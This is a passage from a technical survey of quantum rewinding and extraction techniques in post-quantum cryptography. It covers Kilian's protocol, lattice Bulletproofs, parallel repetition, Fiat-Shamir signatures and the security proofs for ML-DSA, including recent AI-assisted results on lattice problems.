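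If the challenges are all different, the prover can pass a new one only through the part of its state that is still |0⟩. A success leaves a fraction e of that part's weight on |0⟩, and a failure leaves 1 − e. On average, each question therefore multiplies the weight on |0⟩ by e² + (1−e)², or 1 − 2e(1−e). Adding up the chances of success over an unlimited number of questions gives

e / (2e(1−e)) = 1/(2−2e).

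For e = 0.1, the extractor gets 0.56 correct answers in total on average, no matter how many questions it asks. An ordinary prover with the same success rate would give 100 correct answers to 1,000 questions.

### Measuring back and forth

Suppose the extractor could test whether the prover is still in its original state |ψ⟩. It could then restore that state after a question by alternating this test with a measurement of whether the prover would pass challenge r.

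The simplest case is a prover with a single qubit. Let p be the probability that |ψ⟩ passes the challenge. Starting in |ψ⟩ counts as a "yes" to the test, and each later measurement gives the same result as the one before it with probability p. For p = 0.9, the first test after the question returns the prover to |ψ⟩ with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If it fails, the extractor asks the question again and repeats the test, which now succeeds with probability 2 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.18.

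The first test fails with probability 2p(1−p), and each later test succeeds with that same probability. When this probability is small, a run that fails the first test usually needs many more, but few runs fail it. The extractor therefore needs two tests on average for any p strictly between 0 and 1. If p is 0 or 1, the first test always succeeds. The probability that the extractor is still searching after T tests is below 1/T.

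A real prover has many qubits, but Jordan's lemma, from 1875, reduces this to the single-qubit case above. Any two projectors divide the space of states into parts with one or two dimensions, and neither measurement moves anything from one part to another. Within each two-dimensional part, both projectors behave as they do for a single qubit, with that part's own value of p. Alternating the measurements therefore gives the same distribution of results as first drawing a part at random, according to the state's weight in each, and then alternating them on one qubit. The average number of tests is at most two in every part, so it is at most two overall.

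### Restoring the success probability instead of the state

Nobody knows how to carry out the test for |ψ⟩ efficiently. But Chiesa and colleagues noticed that the extractor only needs a state in which the prover passes random challenges about as often as before, even if that state is very different from |ψ⟩.

They recognise such states using essentially the operator A from Unruh's proof, which is the average of the projectors P_c over all challenges c. If A|χ⟩ = p|χ⟩, a prover in the state |χ⟩ passes a random challenge with probability ⟨χ|A|χ⟩ = p, so the eigenvalues of A are success probabilities. Every other state is a superposition of these eigenstates, and its success probability is the weighted average of theirs. For example, an equal superposition of a state that always passes (eigenvalue 1) and one that never passes (eigenvalue 0) has success probability 1/2.

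Let e be the prover's success probability at the start. The ideal test projects onto all eigenstates with eigenvalue at least e/2. It returns "yes" with probability at least e/2, because the average eigenvalue could not reach e if these eigenstates had less weight. After a "yes", the prover passes a random challenge with probability at least e/2.

1. Apply the ideal test and give up if the result is "no".
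2. Draw a random challenge r and measure only whether the prover would pass it. If so, run the prover on r, read its response and run it backwards.
3. Alternate the ideal test with the measurement for r until the test returns "yes".
4. Go back to step 2 until there are enough transcripts.

Reading the response in step 2 does no noticeable harm if the protocol is collapsing, meaning that an efficient prover can't tell whether anyone has measured its accepted response. Kilian's protocol is collapsing if its hash function is. For e = 1/2, each question yields a transcript with probability at least 1/4, so 1,000 transcripts take at most about 4,000 questions on average.

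The method also works on Zhandry's prover. If there are many challenges, |0⟩ is very nearly an eigenstate with eigenvalue e, and all other eigenvalues are close to zero. The ideal test then essentially checks whether the prover is in the state |0⟩. Step 3 restores that state after every question, so 1,000 questions give about 1,000 · e correct answers.

### An efficient approximation of the test

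The ideal test is still hypothetical, so Chiesa and colleagues approximate it by alternating a different pair of measurements. They give the prover a register that holds an even superposition of all challenges, which Unruh's extractor never does. One measurement checks whether the prover would pass the challenge in the register, and the other checks whether the register is still in the even superposition. For an eigenstate with eigenvalue p, each result again repeats the previous one with probability p, so the extractor estimates p from the fraction of results that repeat. If 7,000 out of 10,000 do, then p is about 0.70, with an error of roughly 0.01. Marriott and Watrous introduced alternating measurements for this kind of estimate.

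The approximate test doesn't always leave nearly the same state as the ideal one. For an eigenstate exactly at the threshold, the ideal test always returns "yes", while the approximate one does so only about half the time. The approximate test is also not a projector, so Jordan's lemma doesn't apply to step 3.

Chiesa and colleagues make the estimate a projector by writing its intermediate results into extra qubits, reading only the final verdict and running the rest backwards. The estimate is then meaningful only if the extra qubits start at zero, and after a few rounds of alternation they may no longer be zero. They therefore change the other measurement in step 3 so that it also checks whether these qubits are zero. Most of the paper's technical work is proving that one alternation nested inside another still repairs the prover.

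They state the result in terms of games. Suppose a player has one copy of a quantum state that lets it answer a random question correctly with probability w. For any η > 0, an efficient procedure can use that one copy to answer n questions in a row, getting at least n(w − η) right on average. The number of times the procedure has to run the player's strategy grows roughly as n/η. For w = 1/2, n = 1,000 and η = 0.01, the average is at least 490 correct answers.

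### The theorem and its conditions

Kilian's protocol is therefore secure against quantum provers for any PCP and any collapsing hash function. If the PCP is a proof of knowledge, so is the protocol, at least against efficient provers. The result holds in the standard model, without idealised oracles. Collapsing hash functions exist if Learning with Errors is hard for quantum computers, as shown in the section on Blum's protocol. Kilian's protocol thus became the first succinct argument proven post-quantum secure from a falsifiable assumption, meaning one for which an efficient referee could check a claimed break. Earlier proofs relied on a random oracle or on "knowledge" assumptions, under which whoever produces a certain output must also know certain data, and no referee can test that.

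The same extractor works for any collapsing protocol in which some polynomial number of transcripts yields the witness. When two transcripts are enough, it also works below Unruh's threshold of 1/√C, and it succeeds with probability proportional to e once e exceeds 1/C by some fixed percentage. With a million challenges, it works on a prover that succeeds one time in 2,000, which is half of Unruh's threshold.

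In return, the extractor needs a lower bound on e as input, and its running time grows polynomially in 1/e. If the prover starts from ordinary data, the extractor can estimate e by running the prover many times from the beginning. It can't do this if the prover starts with an unknown quantum state. For such provers, Chiesa and colleagues call their definition of a proof of knowledge incomparable to Unruh's, because it requires a higher success rate but gives the extractor more information.

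They could not determine whether the hash function has to be collapsing, though they suspect that collision resistance alone is not enough. The hash functions from Ambainis and colleagues' oracle construction let a cheating sender choose a short part of the input after publishing the hash. In an ordinary hash tree, the sender would have to control half of the input, which is too long. If every node also hashes a long additional string, the part the sender controls can be long enough to cover both children, and the commitment fails. But this attack is on a modified tree, so it doesn't settle whether Kilian's original protocol needs a collapsing hash function.

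### Rewinding across many rounds

Kilian's verifier asks only one question. In Bulletproofs, another family of succinct arguments, the verifier asks one in every round, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the witness's length. The original versions rely on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, which they aren't for a quantum computer. Newer versions use lattices, but their security proofs covered only classical provers until *Quantum Rewinding for Many-Round Protocols* (Lai, Malavolta and Spooner, 2022) extended measure-and-repair to them.

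The prover in a lattice Bulletproof knows a short vector x that satisfies Ax = y, and each round folds the problem to half its length. As an example with small whole numbers, let A = (3, 5) and x = (1, 2), so that y = 3 · 1 + 5 · 2 = 13.

1. The prover sends the two cross terms, 5 · 1 = 5 and 3 · 2 = 6.
2. The verifier sends a challenge, say 2.
3. Both replace A with 2 · 3 + 5 = 11 and y with 5 + 2 · 13 + 2² · 6 = 55. The prover replaces x with 1 + 2 · 2 = 5.

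The new statement, 11 · 5 = 55, has the same form as the old one. A vector with a million entries shrinks to a single entry in 20 rounds, and the prover then sends that entry.

Three accepted answers to the last challenge reveal the vector from the round before, three of those vectors reveal an earlier one, and so on back to x. A classical extractor collects the answers in a tree that branches three ways in every round. A quantum extractor can't safely measure the whole tree, because the tree shows which challenges the prover could answer, and the prover might detect that this information was read. Lai and colleagues instead combine the three vectors at each branch point into the single vector for the previous round and measure only that. They prove that an efficient prover can't detect this measurement if the (Ring-)LWE problem is hard for quantum computers.

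For this to work, the extractor must run each lower part of the tree as a reversible circuit of fixed length, so it can't keep trying challenges until three have worked, as the classical extractor does. Allowing, say, 1,000 attempts in each of the 20 rounds would lead to 10^60 runs. Lai and colleagues' extractor therefore estimates the prover's success probability after each new challenge and explores further only if the estimate is high enough. Otherwise, it repairs the state and tries another challenge. This way it explores just three branches per round, or about 3.5 billion in all for 20 rounds, and that number grows only polynomially with the length of the vector.

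### Extracting a prover instead of a proof

More efficient succinct arguments use interactive oracle proofs, in which the prover writes several long strings and receives a random challenge before each new one. As in Kilian's protocol, the prover commits to every string and later opens a few positions. There may be no single string to extract, because later strings can depend on the challenges. If the second string depends on a 128-bit challenge, a complete record of what the prover would write could contain 2^128 versions of that string.

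Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Rewinding for IOP-Based Succinct Arguments*, therefore extract a quantum algorithm that acts as the prover in the underlying interactive oracle proof, where the verifier can look directly at the long strings. This is enough to show that the succinct argument is sound, because the underlying proof limits how often any prover can convince the verifier of a false statement. But an extracted algorithm is less useful than an extracted string, which anyone could copy and check. The soundness proof needs no oracles and assumes that the commitments satisfy a version of collapse-binding adapted to openings at single positions. The resulting arguments have the best asymptotic efficiency known for post-quantum succinct arguments in the standard model.

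### When a repaired prover remembers

Measure-and-repair restores the prover's average success rate, but it doesn't erase the prover's memory of earlier questions. This memory is harmless in Kilian's protocol, where the extractor draws a new challenge each time, but it matters in parallel repetition, where the verifier runs many copies of a protocol at once and accepts only if the prover passes them all.

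Running copies of a protocol in parallel doesn't always reduce the chance of cheating, even against classical provers. Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor constructed four-message protocols in which a prover can use the verifier's messages from some copies to cheat in others. Parallel copies do help in public-coin protocols, where the verifier sends only random coins. The classical proof uses a cheating prover that passes all the copies to build one that passes a single copy. The new prover places the real verifier's question among made-up questions for the other copies and checks whether the original prover is still likely to succeed. If not, it rewinds the original prover and tries the same real question with new made-up ones.

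A cheating quantum prover whose state has been repaired could remember the real question and deliberately fail whenever it comes up again. This would hardly affect its average success, since a random question is almost never that one. Huang and Kalai (2025), in *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments*, solve this with a technique called flooding. Between attempts, they ask the prover so many dummy questions that its memory can't hold them all, and they prove that the repaired state is then almost independent of the real question. The number of dummy questions depends on how many qubits the prover has, so the size of its memory must be known. The proof also requires several copies of the prover's initial state.

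If a cheating prover passes one copy of an m-message protocol with probability at most s, Huang and Kalai bound its chance of passing n copies by about 2^(−(1−s)²·n/m²), up to a constant factor in the exponent and a negligible term. For s = 1/2 and m = 4, the exponent is of order n/64, whereas independent copies would give n. Some classical proofs have a similar loss, but a later one removed the dependence on m. It is not known whether a quantum proof can do the same. Huang and Kalai also prove a version for three-message protocols in which the verifier keeps secrets. The question remains open for longer protocols of that kind, and the classical counterexample shows that one would have to modify the protocol first.

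### Interactive hashing

In interactive hashing, a sender answers questions about a secret string until only a few candidates are left. Suppose the string is 101. The receiver asks whether the sum of the first two bits is odd, and then whether the sum of the last two is. Both answers are yes, which leaves 101 and 010. The receiver can't tell which of the two is the secret, and the sender had little control over what the other would be. Cryptographers combine interactive hashing with any one-way permutation (a rearrangement of all strings of some length that is easy to compute and hard to invert) to build commitments that hide their content perfectly.

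The security proof takes a sender that can solve some hard problem for two of the remaining candidates and uses it to solve the problem for a random string Y. This requires Y to remain a candidate until the end. With an ordinary sender, whenever an answer would rule out Y, the extractor rewinds the sender and asks a different question. *A Post-Quantum Interactive Hashing Theorem* (Chevalier, Holin and Vu, November 2026) gives a proof for quantum senders that doesn't restore the sender's success probability.

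Their extractor transforms the sender's state to favour answers compatible with Y. The transformation can't be done efficiently if the sender has no chance of giving such an answer, so the extractor adds a biased coin that, with a small probability, makes it favour the opposite answer. This keeps every relevant probability away from zero.

The transformation also distorts the state, possibly by a large amount. Chevalier and colleagues show that, apart from a constant factor, the distortion has the same effect as a measurement outcome that identifies some candidate Z. So in some runs the extractor deliberately performs this measurement at a random round and favours Z from then on. If the sender ends with solutions for both Y and Z, the extractor still gets the solution for Y. Terms with two distortions correspond to runs in which two strings, both fixed early, survive to the end. The extractor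 plays the last b rounds honestly, and both strings survive those rounds with probability at most 2^−b.

If the sender finds two solutions with probability ε, the extractor solves the problem for Y with probability of order ε²/(2^k q²), where q is the length of the string and 2^k is the number of candidates left at the end. Chevalier and colleagues had written two drafts, one that failed to prove the theorem and one that covered only problems whose solutions are easy to check. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 to combine the two, and it produced the published proof, including the idea of recording the distortions. They then verified the proof. The result gives perfectly hiding post-quantum commitments from one-way permutations. Two other groups proved independently, at about the same time, that such commitments can be built from one-way permutations. The result also lets a classical computer verify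 a quantum computation, using one-way permutations that are easy to invert with a secret key.

### Learning with Errors at the end of 2026

The plain Learning with Errors problem (LWE) still appears to be hard for quantum computers, but some of its more efficient variants no longer do. In plain LWE, the coefficients of the noisy equations are completely random. Ring-LWE and Module-LWE give the coefficients an algebraic structure that shortens keys and speeds up computation.

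On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, for problems on lattices with a common structure (power-of-two cyclotomic rings). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, reports that the algorithm solves some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. For a fixed number of structured components of size n, it takes n^O(log n) steps, which is slightly more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Ignoring constants, that is 2^400 steps when n is 2^20, compared with 2^1,048,576 for an algorithm that takes 2^n steps. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that nobody can still consider these two structured problems hard for quantum computers.

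The algorithm is no practical threat to the encryption standards that use these problems. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the speed-up appears only for extremely large n, while the standards use 256, 512 or 1,024. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of two of the standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Two days after the publication, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that this advisory concerned separate weaknesses found by researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that as of 5 December there was no public record of a practical break of any encryption in use.

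Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards some of its other results as strengthening the case for them. An earlier claim of a fast quantum algorithm had already failed. In August, Daniel Simon proposed a polynomial-time algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely connected to lattice problems. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry soon proved that the algorithm discards information it needs, so correcting the analysis could not make it work.

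Another possible attack, this one classical, builds on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents a derivation, written by ChatGPT, of an attack that would take slightly less than exponential time. The paper extends the attack to unstructured LWE under additional hypotheses, but gives no realistic key size at which it would beat existing attacks. The attack would still take more than polynomial time, so it wouldn't contradict the assumption behind the 2021 theorem.

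Kilian's protocol therefore keeps its security proof from plain LWE. It doesn't need lattices if a hash function not based on them is collapsing, as cryptographers assume SHA-3 is. Lai and colleagues' theorem for Bulletproofs also remains correct, but over power-of-two rings its Ring-LWE version now rests on an assumption that is false for at least some choices of parameters. That alone doesn't give anyone a way to cheat in those Bulletproofs.

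## Fiat-Shamir signatures: extraction through a random oracle

A digital signature has to convince people who read it later, when the signer isn't there to answer a challenge. In the Fiat–Shamir construction, the signer therefore hashes the commitment together with the message and uses the result as the challenge. In the Schnorr example, the commitment was 8. If the hash of 8 and the message is 2, the response is 6, and the signature is the pair (8, 6). Anyone can recompute the hash and do the verifier's check. A cheat can pick a challenge and a response and compute a commitment that fits them, but if there are enough possible challenges, the hash of that commitment and the message will almost never match the one the cheat picked.

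### ML-DSA in small numbers

ML-DSA works this way. The US standards institute NIST adopted it in August 2024 (Connolly 2026, *Security Considerations for ML-DSA*). Most of the security proofs use its earlier name, CRYSTALS-Dilithium. The real scheme uses vectors of polynomials, but single numbers modulo 101 are enough to show the idea. Let the public number be A = 37 and the secrets be s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1. The public key also contains t = A · s₁ + s₂ = 37 · 1 − 1 = 36.

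1. The signer picks a random mask y between −7 and 7, say 5. It computes 37 · 5 = 185, which is 84 modulo 101, and rounds this to the nearest multiple of 20. The commitment is 80.
2. It hashes 80 and the message to get a challenge c, which is 1 or −1. Suppose it is 1.
3. It computes z = y + c · s₁ = 6. If z is not between −6 and 6, it discards the attempt and starts again. Otherwise, the signature is (z, c).

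The verifier computes 37 · 6 − 1 · 36 = 186, which is 85 modulo 101 and also rounds to 80. It then checks that the hash of 80 and the message is 1. The secret s₂ shifts the value only from 84 to 85, and the rounding removes the shift. (The signer also discards attempts in which the shift might change the rounded value.)

Discarding attempts protects the secret. z can equal 8 only if y = 7 and c · s₁ = 1, so anyone who saw that z together with c would learn s₁. Every z from −6 to 6 is equally likely, whatever the secret is.

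### Returning a forger to one hash query

The classical security proof treats the hash function H as a random oracle, an ideal random function that everyone has to query. The extractor answers the forger's queries, so it sees them. After a forgery, the extractor finds the query that contained the forgery's commitment and message, rewinds the forger to that point, gives a new random answer and lets it continue. If the forger uses the same query again, the two forgeries have the same commitment but different challenges. For ML-DSA, subtracting one from the other gives a short vector that solves a random system of linear equations, rather than the signer's key. Finding such a vector is the Module Short Integer Solution (MSIS) problem, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

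Jackson, Miller and Wang (2023), in *Evaluating the security of CRYSTALS-Dilithium in the quantum random oracle model*, give two reasons why this fails for a quantum forger. Nobody can make the forger repeat its random choices, and its queries may be superpositions, so there may be no definite query to return to.

Superposition queries are the defining feature of the quantum random oracle model, which Dan Boneh and colleagues introduced in 2011. Anyone with a quantum computer can run a public hash function on a superposition, so the model has to let attackers do the same with the random oracle. One query turns a superposition of inputs x into a superposition of pairs of x and H(x), and it can include every possible commitment at once. If the extractor reads the query, it gets a single input at random. Reading the query also collapses it, and Liu and Zhandry point out in *Revisiting Post-Quantum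 Fiat-Shamir* that the forger may notice this and refuse to continue.

Both versions of the random oracle model are idealisations. Some artificial schemes are secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function, but practical schemes with security proofs in the model have held up well.

### Measuring one query and continuing

In 2013, Özgür Dagdelen, Marc Fischlin and Tommaso Gagliardoni ruled out a class of quantum security proofs for Fiat–Shamir. They considered only extractors that never measure the forger's queries, because they expected a measurement to disturb the forger uncontrollably. Six years later, Don and colleagues showed in *Security of the Fiat-Shamir Transformation in the Quantum Random-Oracle Model* that an extractor can measure one query and still work. Their method, measure-and-reprogram, turns a forger into a prover that can convince a live verifier.

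1. Choose one of the forger's q queries at random, or its final output.
2. Run the forger up to that point and measure the chosen query. Send the commitment it contains to the verifier.
3. When the verifier replies with a challenge, change the oracle so that the measured input now hashes to this challenge. Toss a coin to decide whether the change already applies to the measured query or only to later ones.
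4. Let the forger finish, and send its response to the verifier.

*The Measure-and-Reprogram Technique 2.0* (Don, Fehr and Majenz, 2020) simplified the proof and made the new prover half as likely to choose the forger's final output as any given query. If the forger makes q queries and succeeds with probability ε, the new prover convinces the verifier with probability at least ε/(2q + 1)².

The coin toss explains the number 2q + 1. For any input x, a forger that uses H and one that uses H changed at x differ only because of the parts of their queries that contain x. If we switch oracles one query at a time, we can write the successful part of the forger's final state as a sum of 2q + 1 vectors, some with a minus sign. Each query contributes two vectors, one for each result of the coin toss, and the final output contributes one. If n vectors add up to a vector of length L, their average squared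 length is at least (L/n)². Choosing one of the 2q + 1 cases at random therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/(2q + 1)² times the original.

The loss is a factor of about four million for 1,000 queries and about 2^122 for 2^60 queries. For an ordinary forger making q queries, the loss is only about q, because it is enough to guess which query matters.

Don and colleagues showed that no general proof can improve the quantum figure by more than a factor of four. A cheat can make up transcripts by working backwards from the challenge, and use Grover's algorithm to search for one whose commitment hashes to its challenge. With C possible challenges and q queries, the cheat succeeds with probability of order q²/C, compared with 1/C against a live verifier.

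Measure-and-reprogram runs the forger only once. To extract a witness, an extractor for the original sigma-protocol must then rewind the new prover. If Unruh's cubic bound applies to that step, a forger that makes 1,000 queries and always succeeds is guaranteed to yield a witness with a probability of only about (1/4,000,000)³, or 1.6 · 10⁻²⁰. The definition allows this loss because it is polynomial in the number of queries, q.

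Fiat–Shamir thus preserves every guarantee that the sigma-protocol gives against cheating quantum provers, but adds no new ones. The protocols attacked in 2014 relative to an oracle were already insecure as proofs of knowledge before hashes replaced their challenges. For the signature scheme Fish, which applies Fiat–Shamir to a protocol like ZKBoo, the proof works if the hash function used for the commitments is collapsing.

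### Several challenges

Some signatures use protocols in which the verifier sends more than one challenge. Don and colleagues extended the method to these in 2020, with a loss of order q^(2n) for n challenges. This bound is optimal up to a factor that depends only on n. They also gave the first security proof in the quantum random oracle model for MQDSS, a signature scheme with two challenges, where the loss grows with the fourth power of q.

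*Improved Quantum Lifting by Coherent Measure-and-Reprogram* (Cojocaru, Garay and colleagues, 2025) reduced the loss for changing the oracle at k points from (2q + 1)^(2k) to 2^(2k) · C(q + k, k)², where C(q + k, k) is the binomial coefficient. Its procedure chooses the queries and changes the oracle in superposition, without measuring along the way. If q is much larger than k, this reduces the loss by a factor of about (k!)². For five points and 1,000 queries, the loss falls from about 10³³ to 7 · 10²⁸. The new bound is tight for finding k inputs that all hash to zero, where the old bound was too large by a factor of about k^(2k).

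For a single point the new formula gives 4(q + 1)², slightly more than before, so it doesn't help ML-DSA. Using it for signatures with several challenges is also difficult, because the resulting algorithm still makes k queries in superposition, whereas a prover has to send a live verifier one definite commitment before each challenge.

### An oracle with an erasable record

Mark Zhandry's compressed oracle, published in 2019, restores some of the classical extractor's view of the queries. An ordinary simulation of a random oracle chooses H(x) the first time someone queries x and records it in a list. Zhandry's oracle starts the entry for each x in an even superposition of all possible values and treats any entry in that state as empty. It stores only the other entries, and q queries can create at most q of them.

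When a forger asks for H(x), the oracle adds the stored value to the forger's answer register bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. This entangles the register with the database entry. For a 256-bit hash, someone who then looked at the database would find x there, except with probability about 2⁻²⁵⁶. If the forger repeats the query with the same register, the value cancels out, and the entry returns to the even superposition and becomes empty again. A permanent record of the first query would leave a trace the forger could detect. Zhandry's record disappears as soon as the forger no longer has any information about H(x), so the forger cannot distinguish this oracle from a real one.

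But looking at the database is still a measurement. Liu and Zhandry built their own 2019 proof for Fiat–Shamir on this oracle and had to deal with a commitment that enters the database at no definite time. A forger can include the commitment with a small weight in each of many queries and learn its hash only from all of them together. It can also make the entry vanish and come back. Liu and Zhandry group the possible histories of the database by when the commitment enters and leaves, and measure just enough to select one group. Their loss is of order q⁹ for q queries, or about 10²⁷ for 1,000 queries.

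### Reading a commitment without rewinding

The database is more useful when the extractor wants a value that the prover has hidden in a hash. Suppose a prover commits to a string s by publishing t = H(s, r) with random bits r. As soon as t arrives, the extractor can measure whether the database contains an input with the hash t, and if so, which one. Don, Fehr and colleagues (2021), in *Online-Extractability in the Quantum Random-Oracle Model*, proved that this hardly disturbs the prover. A new query produces the hash t only with negligible probability, so measuring before the query has almost the same effect as measuring after it. The extractor could therefore postpone the measurement until the prover has finished, when there is nothing left to disturb, and the outcome would be almost the same.

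This is online extraction, meaning that the extractor gets the committed string during a single run, while the prover continues. If the database contains no matching input, the prover will almost certainly never be able to open the commitment.

In ZKBoo, for example, a rewinding extractor needs three transcripts, but an online extractor reads the records of all three simulated parties from the first message and computes the secret key. For protocols of this kind, the online extractor's probability of success is proportional to how much more often the prover succeeds than a trivial cheat would, minus a small error. If the challenge set is large and the prover succeeds one time in a hundred, the extractor finds a witness about as often. Unruh's bound for extraction from two transcripts guarantees a witness only one time in a million. Some error is unavoidable, because a prover that finds a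 hash collision can open a commitment in two ways.

Don and colleagues also used the method for the Fujisaki–Okamoto construction, which protects encryption schemes against attackers who can ask for decryptions. In the security proof, these requests must be answered without the secret key, and immediately, because the attacker may otherwise stop. A ciphertext acts as a commitment to its message, so the extractor can read the message by measuring the database. Two earlier proofs for the unmodified construction did not account for the disturbance caused by such a measurement.

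Several recent results extend online extraction.

- Sharma and Majenz, in *Security of the Fischlin Transform in the Quantum Random Oracle Model*, proved that Fischlin's construction still allows extraction from quantum provers without rewinding. The 2014 oracle attack broke this construction for some protocols, so the theorem presumably needs more than special soundness.
- *Succinct Arguments for QMA in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) applies the compressed oracle to commitments to quantum states. QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP, in which the witness is itself a quantum state.
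- Chiesa, Di and colleagues (2025), in *How to Prove Post-Quantum Security for Succinct Non-Interactive Reductions*, a paper from Eurocrypt 2026, treat hash-based proofs that reduce one claim about a computation to another. Such reductions are useful when many machines share a computation and each has to vouch for the steps before it.

The Eurocrypt paper uses hash trees, as Kilian's protocol does. But with a random oracle, the extractor can read the tree's contents from the database during one run instead of asking millions of questions. This works even if the prover chooses its statement after querying the oracle, a case that earlier work on succinct arguments did not cover. However, it requires an idealised hash function, which Chiesa and colleagues' 2021 proof for Kilian's protocol does not need.

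The construction must also be secure against a kind of rewinding by the prover. A prover that gets an unfavorable challenge can change its last message slightly and hash again, which amounts to returning the verifier to an earlier state. The security condition in the Eurocrypt paper accounts for this, and a purely classical property of the underlying protocol, checked round by round, is enough to guarantee that condition.

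Online extraction recovers only what the prover has hashed. An ML-DSA signer hashes a rounded commitment and a message, never the response or the secret key, so the database doesn't contain what an extractor would need. Some protocols used in password login face a more basic obstacle. Their classical extractor relies on the order of two queries, and Bartusek and Januzelli (2026) prove in *Natural Barriers to Quantum Extraction* that no quantum extractor can replace it.

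### Unruh's longer proofs

Unruh had already avoided rewinding in 2015 by having the prover hash its responses. The prover runs many copies of a sigma-protocol with few possible challenges. In each copy, it computes the response to every challenge and hashes each response separately, using a hash function whose outputs are as long as its inputs. It then hashes all the commitments and hashed responses together, and the result determines which response it must reveal in each copy.

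In the security proof, the extractor supplies a random polynomial as the first hash function. An attacker with a limited number of queries cannot distinguish this polynomial from a random function, but the extractor can invert it by finding roots and so recover the responses that the prover kept hidden. The extractor thus gets two responses to the same commitment from a single finished proof, without acting on the prover's quantum state.

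With two challenges per copy, the proof contains one revealed response and one hashed response of the same length, so the responses take up twice as much space as with Fiat–Shamir. With three challenges, they take up three times as much. The need for a small challenge set can increase the size far more. ML-DSA has about 2^192 possible challenges at its lowest security level, too many to hash a response to each. The signer would have to restrict the protocol to two challenges and run about 128 copies. A response at this level has 1,024 coefficients of 18 bits, or 2.3 kilobytes. By a rough estimate, the responses for these 128 copies would take up 590 kilobytes with Unruh's construction and 295 with Fiat–Shamir, compared with 2.3 kilobytes in a normal ML-DSA signature.

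### What the proofs guarantee for ML-DSA

Eike Kiltz, Vadim Lyubashevsky and Christian Schaffner published the standard analysis of ML-DSA in 2018. It shows that a quantum forger's chance of success is at most the sum of its chances of solving three problems, plus some very small terms. The first problem, Module-LWE, is to tell public keys from random data. The second is MSIS. The third, SelfTargetMSIS, is to find a short vector y and a message such that hashing the message together with a matrix times y gives the last entry of y. Forging a signature under a random key essentially requires solving this third problem.

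| Claim about quantum forgers | Main technique | Covers the standard's parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing genuine signatures hardly helps | changing the oracle to fit simulated signatures | yes |
| Forging from the public key alone is at least as hard as Module-LWE or SelfTargetMSIS | replacing the public key with random data | yes |
| SelfTargetMSIS is hard if Module-LWE is | measure-and-reprogram and collapsing | no, it needs larger keys |
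| Forging is hard without assuming that SelfTargetMSIS is | special keys that allow almost no forgeries | no, it needs a different modulus |

The proof of the first claim had a gap. To answer a forger's requests for signatures without the secret key, the proof uses a simulator that builds transcripts backwards and changes the oracle to match. A real signer hashes every attempt, including those it discards, and at the lowest security level it needs about four attempts on average. The simulator changed the oracle only for successful attempts, which biased the oracle slightly towards challenges that lead to success. Two groups noticed this independently in 2023. Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues, one of the two groups, repaired the proof in *Fixing and Mechanizing the Security Proof of Fiat-Shamir with Aborts and Dilithium* and checked the classical version with the proof assistant EasyCrypt. They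 told NIST's mailing list that the scheme kept its security level with no change to its parameters.

Fallahpour, Fehr and Huang (2025), in *Tighter Quantum Security for Fiat-Shamir-with-Aborts…*, improved the repaired bound. Huang (2026), in *Post-quantum security of cryptographic transformations in the random oracle model*, calculates that at Dilithium's lowest security level, 2^64 signatures and 2^128 hash queries increase a quantum forger's chance of success by at most 2⁻⁸⁵. The calculation requires that nobody can guess a signer's next commitment, which depends on the public matrix. For about one key in 33,000, the relevant square part of that matrix is not invertible, so Huang had to show that such defects are almost always too small to matter.

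The remaining problem is SelfTargetMSIS, which the rewinding argument shows is as hard as MSIS for ordinary computers. Liu and Zhandry proved that the protocol behind this family of signatures is collapsing if Learning with Errors is hard, and they concluded that the signatures are secure without modification. But this conclusion applies to sufficiently large parameters, and a loss of order q⁹ leaves no useful guarantee at practical key sizes.

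Jackson and colleagues gave the first explicit proof that SelfTargetMSIS is hard for quantum computers if Module-LWE is. The proof first uses measure-and-reprogram to turn an algorithm for SelfTargetMSIS into a player in a game. The player names a target and then receives a random challenge. To win, it must produce a short vector whose last entry is the challenge and which the matrix maps to the target. If the original algorithm makes q queries and succeeds with probability ε, the player wins with probability at least w = ε/(2q + 1)², apart from a negligible term.

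In a classical proof, the next step would be to get a second answer from the player. Jackson and colleagues instead run the player on an even superposition of all challenges. The resulting vector contains the challenge, so measuring the vector would also reveal the challenge. They can detect such a measurement, with an advantage of about w², by running the player backwards and checking whether the superposition of challenges is still intact. An algorithm that can detect the measurement can also be used to solve Module-LWE. The player's vector is multiplied by either a Module-LWE sample or random data, and the rounded product is measured. With a Module-LWE sample, the product is nearly the same for every vector in the superposition, so the measurement changes little. With random data, measuring the rounded product has almost the same effect as measuring the vector itself.

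The proof turns a forger that makes q queries and succeeds with probability ε into an attack on Module-LWE with a guaranteed advantage of order ε²/q⁴. For a forger that makes 2^60 queries and always succeeds, that advantage is about 2⁻²⁴⁶. The proof also needs a modulus of about 2^43.5, whereas the standard uses about 2^23. With the parameters Jackson and colleagues propose, public keys are 11.4 times as large as in the original Dilithium and signatures are 3.2 times as large.

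Kiltz and colleagues' variant with special keys is more compact. By Jackson and colleagues' comparisons, its public keys are about four times as large as Dilithium's and its signatures about two and a half times as large. But its modulus rules out the fast multiplication method the standard uses and changes the algebraic structure, so we may not learn much about the standard from the variant's security proof.

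For the parameters used in practice, the security of ML-DSA against quantum forgers therefore rests on directly assuming that SelfTargetMSIS is hard. The proofs also assume that Module-LWE is hard. Anthropic's quantum algorithm casts doubt on that assumption only for polynomials far longer than those in the standard.

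## Oblivious transfer and password protocols whose extractors fail

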